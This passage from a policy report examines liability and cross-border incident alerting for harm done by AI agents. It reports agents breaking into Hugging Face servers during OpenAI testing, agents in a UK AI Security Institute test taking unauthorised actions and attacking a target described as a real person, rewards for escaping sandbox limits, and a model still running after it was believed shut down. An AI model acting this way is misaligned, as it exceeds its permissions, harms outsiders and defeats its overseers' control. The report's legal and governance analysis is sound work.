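The group would probably do better to sue in Amsterdam than in Brazil, even though its witnesses are in Brazil and a judge there knows the law. No treaty requires the Netherlands to enforce an ordinary Brazilian judgment, so after winning in Brazil the group would have to bring a new case in the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2014 that Dutch judges should normally accept a foreign judgment if the foreign court had a recognised basis for hearing the case and treated both sides fairly.

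The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which binds the EU, would not solve this even if Brazil joined. Its rule for accidental harm covers injuries and damage to tangible property, so it would probably not cover damage to a database.

Even with a Dutch judgment, the group can collect from the firm only what the firm can pay. If the firm has 20,000 euros in the bank and no insurance for this kind of loss, its shareholders do not have to make up the difference. Whether the group recovers more depends on how the law divides liability between the firm and the developer. Suppose the loss is 500,000 euros, and the court assigns 60% of the blame to the firm, 15% to the developer and 25% to the group itself. If the firm and the developer are each liable for their entire combined share of 375,000 euros, as they generally would be under Brazil's Civil Code, the developer has to pay whatever the firm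 cannot. If each owes only its own share, the developer pays 75,000 euros and the group receives 95,000 in all.

### Why hacking law fits badly

Criminal law may not cover a break-in by an AI agent, because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to get in. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to punish intentional unauthorised access, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 also punishes it. Fischer and Presta conclude that no party is clearly responsible under the CFAA when an AI system acts by itself.

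The Convention also makes companies liable for crimes that poor supervision allowed. But a person working under the company's authority must have committed the crime, and an AI agent is not a person.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company that deliberately switches off safeguards and leaves its agents connected to outside systems could be liable under a part of the CFAA that covers reckless damage. But recklessness in that provision concerns only the damage, and the defendant must still have intended the unauthorised access. A prosecutor would have to argue that running such an agent amounts to intending what it does. Dutch law leaves more room to find intent, because a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result can count as intending it. Under a test like that, what a company's staff knew about earlier escapes would matter a great deal.

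In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over trades between two automated systems by looking at what the programmer had known. That works for a program that follows fixed rules, because a person chose every rule, but no person decided that the booking agent should use the password.

American officials have shown little interest in interpreting the law more broadly. The Los Angeles Times reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to operators of AI agents. Australia is considering making it an offence to fail to prevent the harm, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

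The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation, and Mondaq suggests they might have a claim based on recklessness or foreseeability. However, the statute bars civil claims for negligent software design, and a developer would certainly argue that the victim's claim is one of these.

### The cases over Hugging Face

Hugging Face has the most direct claim against OpenAI but has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He asked instead for $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* that he described "good conversations" with OpenAI in July. A private settlement might suit both companies, but it would not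 set a precedent for future victims.

Others have acted against OpenAI in the meantime:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Legal basis | What they want | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Consumer protection law | Documents | Subpoena issued |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit | Unfair competition and California's computer access law | An order against further break-ins | Filed; OpenAI says it has no merit |
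| 16 November | California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes in practice, penalties and surrender of profits | Filed; no ruling reported |

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices by failing to ensure that its products were safe. That law concerns how a company treats consumers, so the state does not have to show that anyone meant to hack.

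Private claimants under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. LASST was not a victim of the break-in, but it says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some support. The computer access law LASST relies on also requires knowing access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or by deliberately ignoring the risk.

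California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has brought the broadest case. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because its potential harm to outsiders outweighs its benefit to society. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

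The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted, each defendant would owe $200,000. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face counted during the attack did, each would owe about $42.5 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than either penalty.

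*Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". The warnings OpenAI had in May and June support that claim. So does an Axios report that models in one training run sometimes received a positive reward after getting around their environment's limits, which OpenAI says can reinforce such behaviour. Hugging Face could use the same facts in a negligence claim, and it would also have good evidence of loss, since the agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

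None of these three actions seeks compensation for Hugging Face. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that non-profits filed a separate suit against five AI companies on 12 November, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI.

### Developer or operator: the British test

OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to divide the blame between a developer and an operator. The UK AI Security Institute's July test does raise the question of how to divide it. The institute, a British government body, was running Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, when agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

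The institute controlled the conditions. It allowed internet access, lowered the safeguards and set a task that left room for unintended behaviour, as Eurasia Review recounts. By October it had described further layers of network isolation and real-time monitoring. In a negligence case, a claimant would argue that the institute could have had these in place in July.

Anthropic had shaped the model's behavior. In October the institute reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". An operator would reasonably expect an agent to stop when clearly told that its target is a real, unrelated person, and if it does not, the fault lies largely with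 the model.

If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and a company using the project had lost a million euros, a court would probably hold the institute mainly responsible. The institute knew it was testing a model's attacking skills with the safeguards down, and closing the connection would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. Anthropic's share of the responsibility would depend on what it knew about the model's behaviour and what it had told the institute. The developer would bear more of the responsibility if the customer were an ordinary one such as the travel firm, which buys a model with its safeguards on and has no reason to expect an attack.

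The victim might also struggle to sue, because states are generally immune from claims in one another's courts, with exceptions such as commercial activity. A maintainer in Germany could therefore have to sue the institute in Britain, where people can sue the government for negligence.

### Who should pay

Much of this difficulty comes from the need to prove somebody's fault in a chain of companies. Governments and scholars have proposed at least four ways to settle in advance who answers. The hardest tests are a deployer whom nobody can trace and a deployer with no money:

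| Who answers | If nobody can trace the deployer | If the deployer has no money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The deployer | Nobody pays | The victim bears nearly all the loss |
| The developer | The developer pays, if the victim can identify the model | The developer pays |
| The deployer without proof of fault, with compulsory insurance | A guarantee fund pays, if one exists | The insurer pays, up to the policy's limit |
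| A registered legal entity for the agent | Nobody pays, unless services refuse unregistered agents | The entity pays what it owns |

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, leans towards holding **the deployer** responsible. It says that people remain accountable for what their organisation's agents do, and recommends limiting an agent's access, requiring human approval at important points and agreeing responsibilities with suppliers. The deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions, and is usually the easiest party for a victim to find. But the framework is voluntary and gives the hotel group no claim. A rule based on it would also fail both tests, and someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, attacked by an OpenClaw agent with an anonymous operator, would have nobody to sue.

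One option is to hold the developer liable. A handful of companies make most of the models, they can afford to pay, and one correction to a model protects potential victims of every customer's agents. The Los Angeles Times reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers he opposed a liability exemption that he said AI companies were asking for. However, the developer does not choose the agent's permissions, and a deployer who never pays has less reason to choose them carefully. Developers would also watch customers more closely, which conflicts with the privacy that many business customers have negotiated. Developer liability would not always help when the operator is untraceable. Shambaugh could not have known which developer to sue, because his attacker had switched between several companies' models. The developer of an open-weight model may also have no control over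 how people use it.

**Strict liability with insurance.** Under strict liability, the deployer pays for harm without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance means the money is available. The EU has a similar system for cars. Drivers must have insurance, each country has a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers, and insurers must appoint a representative in every other member state to handle foreign victims' claims. A similar body for AI agents, funded by a levy on developers or insurers, could compensate victims of the anonymous operator as well as the bankrupt travel firm.

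The cost of a fund for harm caused by unidentified agents might be modest. If one session in a million does harm and the average loss is 5,000 euros, the expected cost is half a cent per session. At an average loss of 500,000 euros, it would be 50 cents, which is a lot for a session that only compares hotel prices. Insurers worry more about many losses happening at once. Car accidents are mostly unrelated, but one faulty model release could cause damage at twelve travel firms on the same night. US insurers can already use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business policies, so governments might have to share the largest risks at first. The fund would also need rules against fraud, because people could easily blame an unknown agent falsely. EU countries are allowed to refuse to pay for property damage by unidentified cars for much the same reason.

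Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a registered company that AI agents run but identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace a certified action to the owners. The owners would be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The proposal is also meant to let the law influence agents directly. Arbel and colleagues argue that human liability is not enough once agents act for long periods without close supervision, because no person may know what an agent is about to do. Direct influence requires "thick" identity, meaning a stable unit with consistent goals. Arbel and colleagues also argue that agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so agents that manage an A-corp would avoid conduct that could cost it damages, and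 would share control only with agents that have the same goals. This works only if agents plan ahead and respond to the prospect of losing resources. The booking agent was trying to finish one reservation, and nothing suggests that it would have considered the risk of a lawsuit.

An A-corp could also have too little money to pay for the harm its agent causes. If the travel firm created one with 1,000 euros for its booking agent, the hotel group might recover less than it would from the firm itself, unless the law required minimum funds or insurance. Shambaugh's anonymous attacker would not have registered voluntarily either. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss legal mandates. Registration would at least give every agent a home country, and so a court that could hear claims against it. But owners would probably register in whichever country had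 the weakest requirements, as many shipowners do.

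## When one government should alert others

Deciding who pays for the damage in Brazil does not protect other hotels. If the fault lies in the Californian developer's newest model release, other travel firms' agents may be using strangers' passwords in other countries the same week. Those countries' governments can warn their hotels only if they know about the fault, and no treaty obliges another government to tell them.

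### Reports that nobody reads together

Suppose twelve travel firms run agents on that release, and each agent damages one hotel in a different country. Each national authority would receive at most one report. Mengesha and colleagues pointed out that even inside the EU, nobody is required to combine such reports.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, covers the EU and nineteen countries that have no developer of the most powerful models, so it leaves out the United States and China. It reviews laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills, and records both existing and missing rules. Eight countries had no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had no such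 duty of their own and relied on EU law.

Many existing reporting duties were incomplete. Schwab and colleagues found 27 reporting provisions and checked whether each specified a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen stated no consequence. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence, two in EU law and one covering generative AI in Brazil's courts.

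Some countries send reports of AI incidents through existing channels, such as India's system for cyber incidents. This is quick to set up, but the channels' original reporting criteria still apply. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported.

None of the twenty jurisdictions had a body responsible for reading the reports together. Every duty requires one organisation to report on what it controls, such as a provider on its own model or a deployer on its own agent. The damage to the twelve hotels would therefore be recorded in twelve separate files without triggering a warning.

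### A test for international escalation

A body that did read all the reports would still have to decide which ones other governments need to hear about. In April 2026, Gomez, Ball and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They compared the EU AI Act, its Code of Practice and California's SB 53 with incident rules from fields such as health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation. They collected 27 possible considerations and kept those that are relevant to the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and use facts officials would realistically have.

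Officials apply eight criteria in sequence to reach one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means mobilising an international response, *alert* means sending other countries information or support, and *discard* means taking no international action.

| Step | Question | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the event? | Discard if clearly not; if unsure, continue and keep checking |
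| 2 | Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The proposal excludes no field |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop the system? | Escalate at once if any answer is yes |
| 4 | Does the event share a root cause with another recent one? | If yes, assess them as a group |
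| 5 | Has any type of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Escalate if yes |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if two countries have confirmed harm. If it is only spreading, escalate when containment needs another country's help or the harm is irreversible; otherwise alert |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if yes |
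| 8 | Did an event narrowly avoid severe harm, through a fault that other systems may share? | Alert if yes; otherwise discard |

The time limit in step 4 depends on what the events have in common. It is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, and 60 days for similar uses or victims. It is 90 days when different companies' models behave in the same way, because that takes longer to notice. The twelve travel firms use the same model, so officials would assess their incidents together if they happened within about 30 days of each other.

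Step 6 looks too sensitive. It sets no minimum severity, so a single hotel-booking agent that exposed the records of guests from several countries would apparently trigger full international escalation. Governments would soon tire of responding at that level to minor incidents. Sending only an alert when the harm is minor would fix this.

Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten real incidents and on variations of them. Five of the ten led to escalation, including state-linked hackers' use of Claude for espionage and the use of xAI's Grok to mass-produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Two led to an alert, one of them the OpenClaw agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh. They discarded the other three, including a suspected ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. They also discarded the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets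 because it was military, although their second step excludes no field. They suggest that such cases might need a separate route to defence officials.

The severity scale hardly worked for psychological harm, because its upper levels describe tangible outcomes. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such harm has no start date and always crosses borders, so under the test it would be escalated permanently. Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating when the rate rises above an agreed baseline, much as banks do with fraud losses.

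### Acting early on weak evidence

Step 3 applies even if no harm has occurred. Most reporting laws apply only after harm, which is often too late for an international warning. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them in another country, and the victims there cannot tell where the damage came from.

Early evidence is the least reliable. Governments that escalate on a weak suspicion may cause needless disruption and make the next warning less credible, but waiting for proof may allow preventable harm to spread.

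Governments need to set the threshold for alerting others higher than a comparison of costs alone suggests, or require less of recipients when the evidence is weaker, as the *alert* outcome does. Suppose a needless alert costs governments 1 million euros in staff time and disruption, while failing to warn of a real threat leads to 100 million euros in damage. On average, an alert is then worth sending whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1%. But if most alerts had only slightly better odds than that, nearly 99 in 100 would be false, and recipients would stop reading them.

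Gomez and colleagues deal with uncertainty in two ways. An incident with a doubtful link to AI stays in the process while investigators check the link. For permanent harm, officials start from the worst estimate consistent with the first reports. They calculate total impairment as I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ, where C is the cost per victim, N is the number of victims, D is the irreversible share of the harm (from 0 to 1) and Cᵣ is the cost of returning to a workable state.

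If twelve hotels each suffer 500,000 euros of damage and nobody yet knows whether they have backups, D could be as high as 1, which makes the first term 6 million euros. If backups later restore 90% of what the hotels lost, D falls to 0.1 and the term to 600,000 euros. Officials use only the worst-case D for the first decision, because they can downgrade an incident later but cannot recover the time they lost by underrating it. This reasoning goes back to a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. But the worst case looks bad for almost any unfamiliar incident, so applying the rule strictly could give most of them a higher rating.

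Events at OpenAI in July, three months after the paper, show how much step 3 depends on what a developer understands. Another version was still running for six days after the company believed it had shut down the models mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Arguably OpenAI had no confirmed ability to stop the system during those days, which would have required immediate escalation. But on 27 June, when an alert could have prevented the break-in, its responders thought they were looking at an ordinary test and would have said they could stop it at any time.

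### What the nuclear and health treaties do

Governments already warn one another about radiation and disease. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union took almost three days to announce the accident publicly, and did so only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The duty to notify depends on whether radiation could cross a border and affect safety in another country, regardless of how severe the accident is at home. The seven-level scale of nuclear events is for informing the public, and a rating on it does not trigger the duty.

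The International Health Regulations date from 2005, after China had taken about three months to report SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO). National officials must notify the WHO of any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. They must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza. They do not have to know the cause before reporting an event.

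| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A release that could cross a border and affect safety there | Two yes answers out of four, or a listed disease |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after officials assess the event |
| Who receives notice | Countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency | The WHO |
| If a government is silent | Monitors abroad may detect the radiation | The WHO can use other sources and ask the government to confirm |
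| Late or missing notice | No government admitted to the ruthenium that drifted over Europe in 2017 | In 2019 the WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a notice on a city website |
| Penalty for late notice | None | None |

Researchers traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. China sent the WHO information about the outbreak in Wuhan on 3 January 2020, after the WHO had asked for it. The response can be slow even when a government gives prompt notice. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August.

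Governments have reasons not to alert others. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that reported a fault in a domestic developer's model could expect other countries to block the model.

The nuclear trigger would work badly for AI agents. Few reactor accidents send dangerous radiation abroad, but agents routinely work across borders, so a rule based on crossing a border would cover almost everything they do. The health regulations are a better model because they combine general questions with a short list of events that always count. Step 3 of the April proposal follows that design.

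Both treaties also assume that a government knows what has happened on its territory. With AI agents, the developer often knows before the government does. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in and wrote directly to the Australian agency, and no American authority had a duty to pass on a warning. An international alert system for AI would therefore depend on domestic reporting laws, which most of the countries in the August survey lack.

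### A shared form and a measure of use

National authorities that exchange reports need to be able to compare them. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a common format with 29 criteria and leaves each country free to fit its response to its own laws. If all twelve authorities recorded the model release in the same field, a simple search would link the reports about the twelve hotels.

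A reporting format cannot make companies disclose incidents or authorities share what they receive, and it cannot guarantee that two officials will count a repeated failure the same way. Gomez and colleagues report that more than a third of recent incidents have no identifiable developer, so the most useful field, the developer's name, would often be blank.

Even if countries counted incidents in the same way, the counts would be misleading without a measure of use. Suppose one country records 50 incidents in 100 million agent tasks and another records 10 in 5 million. The first has five times as many incidents, but its rate is 0.5 per million tasks, against 2 per million in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even after allowing for random variation, the underlying rate would be about 0.4 to 0.7 per million in the first country and about 1 to 3.7 in the second.

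Differences in reporting could explain this, though. If the first country's authorities heard of only one incident in ten, the true figure would be 500, or 5 per million tasks, and its agents would be the more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues recommend separating three things that affect a raw count: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often use leads to harm. If the first country recorded 90 incidents in 300 million tasks a year later, its count would be up 80%, but its rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 per million. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", because more people are using the system but each use is less likely to cause harm.

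Usage figures are hard to get because they mostly belong to companies. Harm is also hard to count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found twelve matching entries for 2025. Because some entries described many cases, the twelve represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances.

A rate is useful for deciding which agents need stricter rules but less useful for deciding whether to send an urgent warning, because a new fault may have harmed only three hotels so far and still be present in every copy of the agent.

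### Who should pass on the warnings

A central body could read all twelve reports and send one warning to every country. The Grok case is a good argument for one. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations, but a commentary in Just Security calls the global response a failure, even though no country protects child sexual abuse material as free speech. However, a central body would need a treaty, and states would have to trust it with reports about their own companies' faults. Its files would also list unrepaired weaknesses, making them a target for intelligence services.

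Sovereignty may be the hardest objection to overcome. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) proposes working around such resistance by having governments and institutions draft treaty texts in advance, ready to use when a crisis makes agreement possible. It suggests that UN offices could keep these texts, so that a response would not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty.

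**A network of national institutes** could start sooner because several countries already have public bodies that test AI models. Chatham House recommends giving these institutes formal crisis-response duties, funding to carry them out, and conditions for action that governments set in advance. The EU has a similar network for cyber crises, EU-CyCLONe, which becomes active when an incident is too large for one member state to handle or significantly affects at least two.

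However, EU members share laws and courts, but most countries with an AI institute do not. Schwab and colleagues found that, among the evaluation bodies they surveyed, only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. A country without an institute would also need some other way to receive warnings. According to The Future Society (2026), an AI policy non-profit, response capacity for AI incidents exists in plans but not in practice. Countries report to the WHO every year on their capacity to handle disease outbreaks, and Gomez and colleagues propose a similar self-assessment for AI.

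**Bilateral contacts** need agreement from only two governments, which can choose a phone number and keep the conversation secret. Secrecy matters when a warning might reveal what a model can do. However, these contacts can fail when relations are worst. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to reopen it, but they used it little. Bilateral contacts also exclude all other countries, including Brazil.

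Secrecy is less of an obstacle if warnings are short. A government could tell others that agents running a certain release have been using login details they find on public pages, and that companies should check their access logs. A hotel, for example, could act on this warning without seeing the model, the developer's instructions or the name of the first victim.

A network of institutes looks like the most practical start, since the staff and some of the working relationships already exist. One member would still need to collect and compare the reports. Otherwise each institute would have only some of the information, as the national authorities do now.

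### What governments had agreed by December 2026

On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the system might cover rogue AI operating anywhere in the world and autonomous actions that the other side could mistake for an attack.

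Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they had established a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump added that the United States would not share its advances in AI.

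In a November speech, Bessent said the United States and China were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Later that month, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. VOA reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement included this.

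The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* points to weaknesses in the channel, including mistrust, commercial competition and the absence of private companies, which usually learn of an incident before their governments do. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models' abilities by training on their output, which China denied. Still, using the channel for minor incidents could build some trust between the two sides. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

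Agreements among more countries are even weaker. Gomez and colleagues found that the declarations from the international AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris contain no binding thresholds or response procedures. The EU's cyber rules require cooperation between member states, but they cover an AI incident only if it also disrupts a service they protect. If the faulty release damaged hotel bookings in Rio, Lisbon and Shanghai on the same night, the new channel might carry a warning from Washington to Beijing, but only if the two governments decided that the damage counted as an AI incident.
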